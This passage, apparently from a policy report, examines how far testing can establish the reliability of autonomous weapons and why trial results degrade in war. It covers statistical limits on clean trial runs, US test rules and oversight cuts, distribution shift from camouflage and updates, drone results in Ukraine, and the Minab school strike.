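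The two views are also less opposed than they first appear, because "inevitable" says nothing about how often. Suppose each friendly flight in Iraq had a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in a Patriot shootdown. Over the war's 41,000 allied flights, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^41,000 ≈ 0.87

If better development had made the system ten times safer, the chance would have been about 0.19. Over ten wars of the same size, it would rise back to 0.87. Scharre would be right that an accident was almost certain eventually, but the developers would still have prevented about nine in ten shootdowns.

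The main disagreement is over remedies. If most of the danger comes from known defects, the best remedy is to fix them and involve operators earlier. If it comes from unforeseen interactions, fixes can create new interactions, as the partly updated clock software did at Dhahran. Extra safeguards can too. IFF exists to protect friendly aircraft, but the Patriot's designers had made a missing reply one of the signs of a missile, so a broken IFF made the Tornado look more dangerous than it would have in a system without that rule.

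For the Patriot, the evidence favours the procurement explanation, since testers had found the classification problem before the war. The *Gettysburg* case is harder to assign to one explanation, because a known fault became deadly through a chain of events that nobody had planned for. An assessor can act on both explanations. The developer should provide a list of every unexplained or uncorrected error from earlier trials and show that the people who will launch the weapon know about each one. The assessor should then ask how much harm the weapon could do if two of those errors occurred on the same flight.

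## Working out how much testing would be enough

An assessor who has traced every known error through the chain still has to decide how many trials to demand. The main US directive and the treaty rule on new weapons both require checks before use, but neither sets an acceptable failure rate. The number of trials needed depends on the rate somebody chooses and on how many different situations the weapon will be used in.

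### What the official rules demand

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from its operator.

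The directive gives no figure for "sufficient". It requires the standard to match the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It describes minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This is reasonable, since a weapon could avoid all unintended attacks by never attacking, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

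Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive's section on testing contains no such exception. A section of the 2026 defence act on notification of waivers also adds provisions on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

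CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

Congress may also put testing requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, specify criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Most of the draft's language on autonomy comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Coons and Reed (2026). The House version of the defence bill has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon.

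The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. It took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day its parent instruction, 5000.98, appeared. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists two new guidebooks on software and AI testing in early 2025, but no revision of that instruction by April 2026. The Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) covers testing while a system is still in development.

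Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article, which dates from 1977, doesn't specify a test method or number of trials, or require states to publish results. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before the weapon enters service.

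A lawyer conducting such a review relies on the testers, because one question is whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target at all, and for a fully autonomous weapon the answer depends partly on error rates. New treaty rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules.

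### The Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new American weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that redundant functions in the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

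GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts for the office that total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. It also shows that the number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four if the list stayed the same length. An August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives a larger cut, from 126 posts to 30.

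GAO found that the reorganisation simplified some procedures. But the staff who assess individual weapons reported having more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, and the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

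Weapons that reach troops by a faster route get less independent scrutiny. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route. Directive 3000.09 requires testing even for programmes the office does not oversee, but the armed service that wants the weapon may then be the only one judging the results. Outsiders can no longer check much, because the office had removed its public annual reports from its website by the end of July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) says members of Congress have challenged the removal.

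### What a run of clean trials supports

Call a trial clean if the weapon does not attack a wrong object. If the true chance of a wrong attack is p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians ask which p would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

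(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure. Both figures come from the rule of three, which estimates the upper limit on the failure rate as three divided by the number of trials.

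The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the trials can't show that. The 95 per cent is how often the method would reject a weapon whose error rate is at the limit, not the chance that this particular weapon is below it. If twenty companies each submit a drone that attacks a wrong object 1 per cent of the time, about one of the drones will get through 300 trials without an error by luck.

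A weapon can also fail the test even though its true failure rate is below the limit. A drone with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs a true rate of about 0.035 per cent, nearly thirty times lower than the limit. Developers will therefore see failures, and the test plan should set out in advance how to handle them. After one failure, the limit becomes about 4.7 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n, so supporting 1 per cent takes about 474 trials in total. After two, it takes about 630. If the developer corrects the software instead, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different weapon.

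An assessor also has to check what the developer counted as a trial. A drone flying over an empty field cannot attack the wrong vehicle, so 300 such flights provide no evidence about false alarms. For that purpose, a trial should be an encounter with something that is not a target. Even 300 clean encounters, meaning ones with no wrong attack, may be too few, because they only support a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. On the road described earlier, with 980 civilian vehicles, that rate would mean about ten wrong attacks. It would take 2,940 clean encounters to support a rate low enough that no more than one wrong attack would be expected there.

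Repeated flights over the same place are worth less than they appear. Take 300 flights made up of ten at each of 30 sites, where the results at any one site have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for overlapping observations used earlier for successive images gives

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The 300 flights are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which support a rate below 5.5 per cent.

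### Twenty-four thousand combinations

So far the calculation has treated all trials as samples of one situation. A commander wants to know whether the weapon is safe in the conditions on the day of launch, and those can combine in many ways. With five kinds of weather, four of light, six terrains, ten target types, five kinds of concealment and four levels of jamming, the number of combinations is

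5 × 4 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 24,000

At 300 trials each, that makes 7.2 million trials, which would take a test range 197 years at 100 a day. The list also leaves out viewing distance, and adding just three distances would triple the total to 21.6 million.

Even all those trials would not reliably clear every combination. If 1,000 of the 24,000 combinations had a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, about 49 of them would still complete 300 trials without a failure by chance.

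No army tests weapons this way, and engineers can reasonably argue that none needs to. Many of the combinations are nearly the same, some hardly ever occur, and a few are much more dangerous than the rest. Each of these facts can eliminate the need for many trials, but only if a further assumption holds.

| Approach | Trials in this example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the combinations into 240 groups | 72,000 | The failure rate is about the same throughout each group |
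| Draw trials at random from the expected mix | 300 | The mix in use matches the expected one, and an average is informative enough |
| Cover every pair of conditions | At least 18,000 | No failure requires three or more conditions together |
| Fully test the 200 most dangerous combinations | 60,000 | Somebody can identify them in advance |

Grouping works well when the conditions have similar physical effects, as two kinds of light drizzle probably do. But in this example each group contains 100 combinations, so each combination gets only three of the group's 300 trials. If the weapon attacks wrongly 10 per cent of the time in one combination and never in the rest, there is a 73 per cent chance that no wrong attack occurs in that combination's three trials.

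Random sampling reduces the testing needed the most. If testers draw 300 situations from the mix the weapon will really meet and it fails in none of them, the result supports the claim that its average failure rate is below 1 per cent, however many combinations of conditions exist. But a low average doesn't rule out frequent failures in a rare combination. One that occurs once in 1,000 flights has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in 300 trials. If the weapon always fails in that combination, the average rises by just 0.1 percentage points. The claim would still be correct for the war as a whole, but badly wrong for a brigade that spent a week fighting in those conditions.

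A plan to test every pair can cover many pairs in one trial. A flight over snow at dusk against a camouflaged truck tests snow with dusk, snow with camouflage and dusk with camouflage. The two longest lists, ten target types and six terrains, make 60 pairs, so the plan needs at least 60 combinations.

Testing only pairs of conditions might miss a failure when a weapon has several safeguards. Darkness disables the visible camera, ground as warm as the target disables the thermal camera, and jamming prevents the drone from checking by satellite that it is inside its permitted area. Any two of these conditions leave one safeguard working, but on a warm night with jamming, no safeguard works. The errors on the *Gettysburg* also arose from more than two conditions together.

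Testers can run even fewer tests if they fit a statistical model to the results. If each condition adds its own fixed amount to the risk, the model can predict the risk for all 24,000 combinations, including those nobody tested, from only 29 numbers: one starting value, and one for each weather, terrain or other setting beyond the first in its list. This method would also miss the danger on the warm night, which comes from the interaction of the three conditions.

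Ranking combinations by danger concentrates testing where mistakes would do the most harm, such as on roads with buses. But the ranking depends on people's expectations, which have been wrong before. The US Navy carefully tested the path of the Mark 14 torpedo but took the fuze for granted. Adding random trials is a partial remedy. Testing each of the 200 combinations judged most dangerous 300 times, plus 300 trials drawn at random from the expected mix, takes 60,300 trials, less than 1 per cent of the full programme. If the random trials produce failures that were not expected from the ranking, the ranking needs revising.

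### Limits on proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier and with stricter targets. A common target for an airliner's most dangerous failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, test flights would have to total three billion hours without a failure to support a claim of meeting that target. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or 10,000 aircraft about 34 years.

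Butler and Finelli (1993) examined and rejected ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One way is to plot how the time between failures lengthens as developers correct faults, then project the trend forward. They showed that such projections still require far too much testing when the target is this strict.

Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions would fail together only once in ten billion hours. But people make similar mistakes on hard problems. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written programs ran a million test cases, and two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. Showing that versions fail independently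 at very low rates would take about as many hours of testing as the method was supposed to save.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean record should change someone's mind. If an observer begins with no view about the failure rate and the software runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for another t without failing is only about one half. The same holds for trials. For someone who begins by thinking every failure rate equally likely, the chance of n further clean trials after n clean ones is

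(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1)

which is 50.1 per cent when n is 300. An army that has seen 300 clean trials and launches another 300 drones should therefore not be surprised by a wrong attack. An observer with good reasons to trust the software could be more optimistic, but then part of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the trials. Littlewood and Strigini considered what sound engineering practice and other evidence could add. They concluded that combining the evidence would help, but not by enough to support the strictest targets.

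Testing a drone can still be useful, and neither paper implies otherwise. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 100,000 times fewer trials than supporting one in a billion, and a well-funded programme could conduct the 30,000 encounters needed with unarmed drones. Testing becomes difficult again when an army uses the weapon in very large numbers. With a million fully autonomous drones, each with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a wrong object, the army should expect 100 wrong attacks. To support an expectation of no more than one, it would need three million trials without a wrong attack.

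A mathematical proof can replace some of those trials. Developers can prove that software never issues an attack command when the calculated position is outside a boundary, because they can write down exactly what the software should do. They can't prove that every object the classifier labels "tank" is a tank, because nobody has an exact definition of how a tank looks. The boundary proof also doesn't correct errors in the calculated position.

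### Laboratory, simulation, range and combat

The trials in these calculations can take place on a computer, on a test range or in a war. These settings differ in how many trials a developer can run and in how closely the trials resemble the weapon's actual use.

| Kind of trial | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Error rates on thousands of labelled images; delays on the real computer | How the drone's own movement changes what it sees next |
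| Simulation | Behaviour in millions of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Effects that the designers left out or modelled wrongly |
| Range | How the real sensor, tracker, steering and fuze work together against known objects | Rare failures; behaviour among real civilians or a real enemy |
| Combat | Performance against an enemy in real terrain and weather | Reliable error rates, unless somebody independently records what was there |

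Claims of very low failure rates usually depend on simulation, because only simulation can supply millions of trials. But in the experiments by Feng and colleagues and in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, scores on simulated haze were a poor guide to how much a remedy would help on real haze, which suggests treating such claims with caution. These experiments covered only detectors in haze. Simulation may be better at predicting other things, such as how far a drone travels during a delay, which follows from simple mechanics.

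Developers can check a simulation by repeating some of its trials on a range, but these trials can show that the simulation is wrong much more easily than they can show it is right. Suppose a simulation predicts one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, and the weapon then makes two in the first 100 on the range. If the prediction were right, the chance of that would be about one in 20,000, so the simulation is almost certainly wrong. But 100 encounters without a wrong attack would not confirm the prediction, because they are also consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. Confirming it directly would take 30,000 encounters on the range, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

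The assessor can still gain confidence in the simulation indirectly, by comparing it with real flights on details that occur in every flight. If it correctly predicts confidence scores, tracking errors and the distance at which the drone first recognises a vehicle, its predictions of rare failures become more believable, though they are still extrapolations. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, accepts that digital models are central to faster testing, but writes that developers must combine them with live data to validate and update them.

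In range trials, testers know what every object is, so they can count the wrong choices afterwards. But the trials are few and use cooperative targets. Staff park the same few vehicles in the same clearings and schedule flights for good weather. The drone that wandered for 20 minutes over western Ukraine did so because of unexpected rain. Testers who cancelled flights at the first sign of rain would have missed the problem.

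Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy in real weather, but errors are hardest to count there, and every false alarm can kill someone. A small combat trial also establishes little. Even if someone had confirmed that none of the ten drones reportedly sent out near Bakhmut attacked a wrong object, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

The four kinds of trial are most useful in combination. Laboratory tests and simulation can find the conditions in which the weapon seems weakest, and range trials can then concentrate on those. This makes failures more likely to appear, so the assessor must not treat the failure rate in the hardest trials as the rate in ordinary use. Underestimating the failure rate by relying on easy trials is a worse error. For example, a developer who adds 29,000 easy simulated encounters to 1,000 hard ones on the range cannot justify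 quoting an upper limit of one in 10,000 for the failure rate.

### Failures nobody knows to look for

UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, distinguishes between failures that testing has revealed and those that nobody knows to look for. If testers know that a classifier labels tractors as tanks in snow, they can count how often this happens, tell commanders, and see whether new training pictures help. Testing will not reveal this failure if nobody included tractors in the trial or wrote down that attacking one would count as an error.

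More trials uncover unknown failures only if they include the situations that cause them. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, which provided evidence of how the software handled ordinary traffic but little of how it would handle someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

Testers can estimate part of what they have missed from the failures they have seen. They sort the failures by cause and count how many causes appeared exactly once. The chance that the next trial will reveal a new cause is roughly

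causes seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 1,000 trials produced twelve kinds of failure and seven of them occurred only once, the estimate is 0.7 per cent. An army flying 10,000 missions in the same conditions should then expect dozens of failures of kinds the testers had never seen, although some of those kinds would occur more than once. If all twelve kinds had occurred several times in the trials, the estimate would be close to zero, and the testers would have some reason to think they had found most of the kinds of failure those conditions could produce.

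An assessor can be much less sure about one weapon than about another with the same failure rate. If a weapon failed twenty times for a single reason, one correction may make it much safer, but if it failed for twenty different reasons, it probably has many more faults that have yet to appear.

The estimate applies only to situations like those in the trials. Trials without ambulances, for example, do not measure how the weapon responds to them. Finding other failures requires tests with objects and events that the developers did not think of, and people who did not build the weapon are more likely to suggest these. Farmers, bus drivers and paramedics from the area where an army intends to use it could name vehicles and habits that the engineers missed, such as a hay trailer under a camouflage-coloured tarpaulin or an ambulance parked inside a barn.

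## Why test results go out of date during a war

Every calculation in the previous section assumes that the weapon will be used in situations like those in its trials. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained and tested on and those in which it is used. It can multiply a weapon's errors even if all the parts work and the software has not changed since the tests.

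### What changes between the trials and the front

The landscape changes with the seasons, so a drone tested in summer may have to fly over bare trees in November and snow in January. The fighting changes it too. Shells crater the fields and destroy landmarks, and wrecks accumulate along the roads. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign "Black" describes flying the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Its software can pick out targets for a person to confirm, but he says it can't tell a destroyed target from a working one.

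Suppose testers film a road with five working tanks and five wrecks, then film it again a year later, when it has five working tanks and 45 wrecks. If the software labels 90 per cent of both kinds "tank", half of those labels are on working tanks in the first film but only a tenth are in the second, even though its error rate for each kind of object is the same in both.

The fighting may also move. CSIS describes how Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, trained its first recognition models in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles mostly stopped driving past such cameras, and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles at different sizes and from different angles.

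When civilians move, the share of correct alarms can change even if every vehicle looks the same. On the example road, where 20 vehicles in 1,000 were military, 27 per cent of the first classifier's alarms were correct. If troops leave and residents return, so that only 5 vehicles in 1,000 are military, that share falls to 8 per cent.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) also lists changes in uniforms and legal definitions. A new uniform changes how people look in pictures, while a new definition changes the correct label for pictures that look the same as before, so developers have to relabel old pictures as well as collect new ones.

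Jamming can make test requirements obsolete, so a drone that meets all of them may still fail in combat. The American company Skydio told CSIS that it had designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine Russian jamming cut its communications and shortened its range.

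An enemy can also look for the system's mistakes. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia repainted aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. A drone's software might then fail to match the aircraft to the stored image.

This kind of search makes an average result misleading. If software recognises 85 per cent of vehicles painted in any of nine patterns, but only 35 per cent of those painted in a tenth, testers who use all ten equally will report an average of 80 per cent. An enemy who notices that vehicles with the tenth pattern survive more often will paint the rest the same way, and the rate will fall to 35 per cent. The earlier section on classifiers described how an opponent can find such weaknesses deliberately.

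### When the enemy has altered half its vehicles

Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of vehicles that look as they did in the trials and 50 per cent of those the enemy has altered with nets, branches or new paint. Once the enemy has altered half of them, the classifier recognises

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

or 70 per cent. The rate falls steadily as the altered share grows:

| Share of vehicles altered | Recognised | Missed |
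|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| A quarter | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 70% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 60% | 40% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The figures are invented but not extreme, since camouflage cost the detector tested by Stein and colleagues nearly 30 points.

If testers have measured the rates for both unaltered and altered vehicles, and crews can report how many vehicles now look different, a commander can read the present rate from the table. The table cannot cover an alteration that nobody had thought of at the time of the trials, because testers never measured a rate for it. The average may also understate the military loss, since an army will probably hide its air-defence launchers before its old trucks.

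Camouflage can also endanger civilians because of how developers respond to it. If the software misses too many tanks, the obvious quick fix is to lower the minimum score at which it accepts a label. After one such reduction on the example road, the software flagged three times as many civilian vehicles but only one more military vehicle.

### How far the error rate can move

There is a general limit on the damage a distribution shift can do. It uses a measure called the total variation distance. To calculate it, list every possible situation, take the difference between its share of the trials and its share of the war, ignore the minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

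distance = ½ × Σ |share in trials − share in war|

The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if nothing from the trials ever occurs in the war. If the software stays the same,

change in error rate ≤ distance

The distance between the trial and wartime mixes of situations is the share of trial situations that one would have to replace to get the wartime mix. At worst, the weapon handled every removed situation correctly and fails in every replacement, so its error rate rises by that share.

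In the altered-vehicle example, the share of unaltered vehicles fell from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, and the share of altered ones rose from zero to 50 per cent. The distance between the old and new mixes is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the error rate could have risen from 10 per cent to as much as 60 per cent. It rose to 30 per cent because the classifier still recognised half of the altered vehicles.

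A "situation" here must include both the image and the correct identification of what it shows. If a barracks becomes a school but looks the same from above, the situation has changed because the correct identification is now "school".

The limit is least reassuring for weapons with very good test results. Suppose 30,000 test encounters without a wrong attack support a wrong-attack rate below one in 10,000. If the wartime mix differs from the tested one by a distance of 0.01, the limit on that rate becomes 1.01 per cent, about a hundred times higher. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out one that high.

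Nobody can measure the distance between trial and wartime conditions before the war, because it depends partly on situations that have not happened yet. Measuring it during the war is also difficult. Hardly any two images are identical, so testers have to sort them into groups and compare how common each group is, which gives only a minimum for the distance. If 30 per cent of enemy vehicles now carry metal cages and none did in the trials, the distance is at least 0.3. It could be much larger, since the roads, the light and the wrecks may have changed as well.

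An assessor can still use the limit to check a developer's reasoning. A developer who claims that the tested error rate will hold at the front assumes either that the distance is small or that the differences don't affect the software. The second assumption is sometimes reasonable. For example, changing every vehicle's number plate would make the distance large but probably not affect a tank detector. The developer should say which assumption applies and give evidence for it.

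### Testing again after each update

Developers can respond to a distribution shift by retraining the software on new pictures, but the count of error-free trials then restarts from zero. Retraining adjusts the same numbers that the software uses for every object, so pictures of caged tanks can change how it labels tractors.

A new version can make fewer errors overall and still make some that the old version did not. If the old version mislabels 100 of 10,000 test objects and the new version mislabels 80, the new one may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 others, which could be mislabeled ambulances.

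Starting all the trials again is not the only choice. Testers can replay recorded flights through both versions and find every object on which the two make different decisions. On those recordings,

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of decisions that changed

If the old version made three wrong attacks in 30,000 recorded encounters and the new version decides differently in 150 of them, the new version made at most 153 wrong attacks. People can find the exact number by examining only the 150 changed decisions, which might take a day.

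Replaying old recordings is not enough to test updated software, because the recordings come from old situations and the update was meant to deal with new ones. A drone that recognises a vehicle sooner will also turn towards it sooner and see things the old drone never recorded, so some new flights are always necessary. Earlier trials of an unchanged fuze remain useful as long as the new software does not alter the speed or angle at which the drone hits its target.

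Drone designs in Ukraine change so quickly that fully retesting the strictest claims is impractical. According to CSIS, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024, about one every two days. A new design may carry an existing software module, but a different camera or a faster airframe changes the software's input. ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of such modules, takes several weeks to a month to fit one to a new drone.

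A test range that runs 100 encounters a day can complete 300 in three days, which is enough to check a 1 per cent limit on wrong attacks after every weekly update. Checking a limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters, or 300 days. With weekly updates, the developer would release more than 40 further versions in that time, so the results would apply to an outdated version.

### Good trials and poor results in Ukraine

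The HX-2 is the best-documented recent case of a drone with very different results in trials and at the front. It is not fully autonomous, since a pilot confirms each target before the drone makes its final approach. UNITED24 Media reports that it was said to have hit its target in all 17 launches in a secret German trial at Munster in October 2025. Militarnyi, summarising an investigation by the German newspaper *WELT*, reports that a Ukrainian document recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases in combat, or 36 per cent.

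Both samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Seventeen hits in a row are consistent with a true hit rate as low as about 84 per cent, but even at that rate, the probability of five hits or fewer in 14 in combat would have been below one in 10,000. The true rate in combat could plausibly lie anywhere between 13 and 65 per cent.

The journalists attributed most of the misses to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and a touch control that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres, and not mainly to Russian air defences. Militarnyi also cites a Bloomberg report that only 25 per cent of the HX-2s in one unit's front-line tests launched, which three sources blamed on the catapult. Five hits in 14 cases is more than 25 per cent, so either the 14 cases exclude failed launches or the two figures come from different flights. If both figures are right and the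 14 cases were all drones in the air, about 9 in every 100 drones placed on the catapult would have hit a target.

Helsing disputes much of this. It denied a high rate of failure at take-off and said it did not know of the presentation on which Bloomberg relied, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). A spokeswoman for the German defence ministry told reporters that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post. In a statement quoted by Chomsky in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company reported hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It also said that the unit which tested the drone at the front asked for over 1,000 more. That request is evidence that some soldiers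 found the drone useful, but it does not show how often the drone hit its targets.

In July 2026 Helsing told DW that too few HX-2 drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to Russian jamming. It did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate. If so few have flown, there is also too little evidence to confirm that the drone's trial results hold at the front.

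A DW reporter watched one mission near Pokrovsk in March. The crew had chosen the day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud. The motor failed to start at first, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and the crew gave up when clouds returned and made navigation difficult. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment, in better weather. Because crews choose days by the forecast, even combat results may be better than the drone would achieve in average weather.

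Even a harder exercise may not reproduce conditions at the front. In 2026 the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets (88 per cent) in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*, during a deliberately disorderly exercise with units on the move. That rate is much closer to the result at Munster than to the one from Ukraine. The drone may have improved in the meantime, or the exercise may have left out whatever caused the problems in Ukraine.

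The American company Anduril is a less clear example. Razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius drones in 2024 because jamming cut their communications and they missed targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. But two Altius drones also failed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes how one of the company's drones fell 2.4 kilometres out of control over a Florida base. Anduril told Semafor that such incidents are part of innovation by trial and error. Since the Altius had problems both in Ukraine and in the US tests, the gap here is between the company's claims and its results, and the tests may have been a fair guide to how the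 drone performs in combat.

A demonstration is weaker evidence than any of these trials. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firm The Fourth Law makes cheap vision modules for drones, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was a completely different challenge.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school in Minab. The Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon, because people select its target before launch. They had selected this target using information that was once correct but had gone out of date, and the strike would still have counted as a hit in a test of the missile's accuracy.

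The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigation would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. The available information comes mostly from officials speaking anonymously and from outside researchers. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

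A preliminary military inquiry traced the error to old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. A US official told AP (2026) that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who prepared the targets did not know. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), found that the analyst had entered this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch.

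Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the databases also carried more general warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. This is compatible with the account of the lost note, because commanders could have seen that the file was old without seeing that somebody had corrected it.

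American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and there were fewer people than before who might have caught the error. US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site, according to Erfan's summary. A former Pentagon official told AP that cuts had also stopped updates to the lists of protected sites, which staff already knew were out of date.

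Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its sources, adding that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite pictures had little reason to doubt the target. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among several causes. Some staff had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag stale information, but it did not.

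These accounts are easier to reconcile than Erfan's headline suggests. People had supplied the wrong information, and some of their colleagues assumed the software was checking it. None of the accounts describes software mistaking a school for a naval base. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

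An autonomous weapon also carries information that people loaded before launch, such as its permitted area, stored pictures of the ground and the locations of any protected sites. Someone has to date each item, check it again before use, and make sure a correction entered in one system reaches the weapon. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. This check might well have identified the school at Minab, which had its own website, but it would not help with a shelter that opened in a warehouse last week.

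### Whether complete testing is impossible

Colijn and Podar argue that even comprehensive testing cannot capture all the risks of an autonomous weapon, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They conclude that nobody can reliably control such weapons.

Testers can measure the overall rate of wrong attacks without knowing any of the causes if they draw situations at random from a known mix, just as a drug trial can reveal a side effect nobody predicted. They must be able to recognise a wrong attack when it happens, and the result applies only to the mix they sampled.

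Testers could include most of what they leave out of that mix if they had more money. The 7.2 million trials in the earlier example would take one range 197 years, but a hundred ranges could finish them in about two. An army can wait for snow, tow wrecks onto the range, hire farmers to drive past and repeat the trials after every update. When a developer says winter testing was impossible, the usual reason is the budget or the delivery date.

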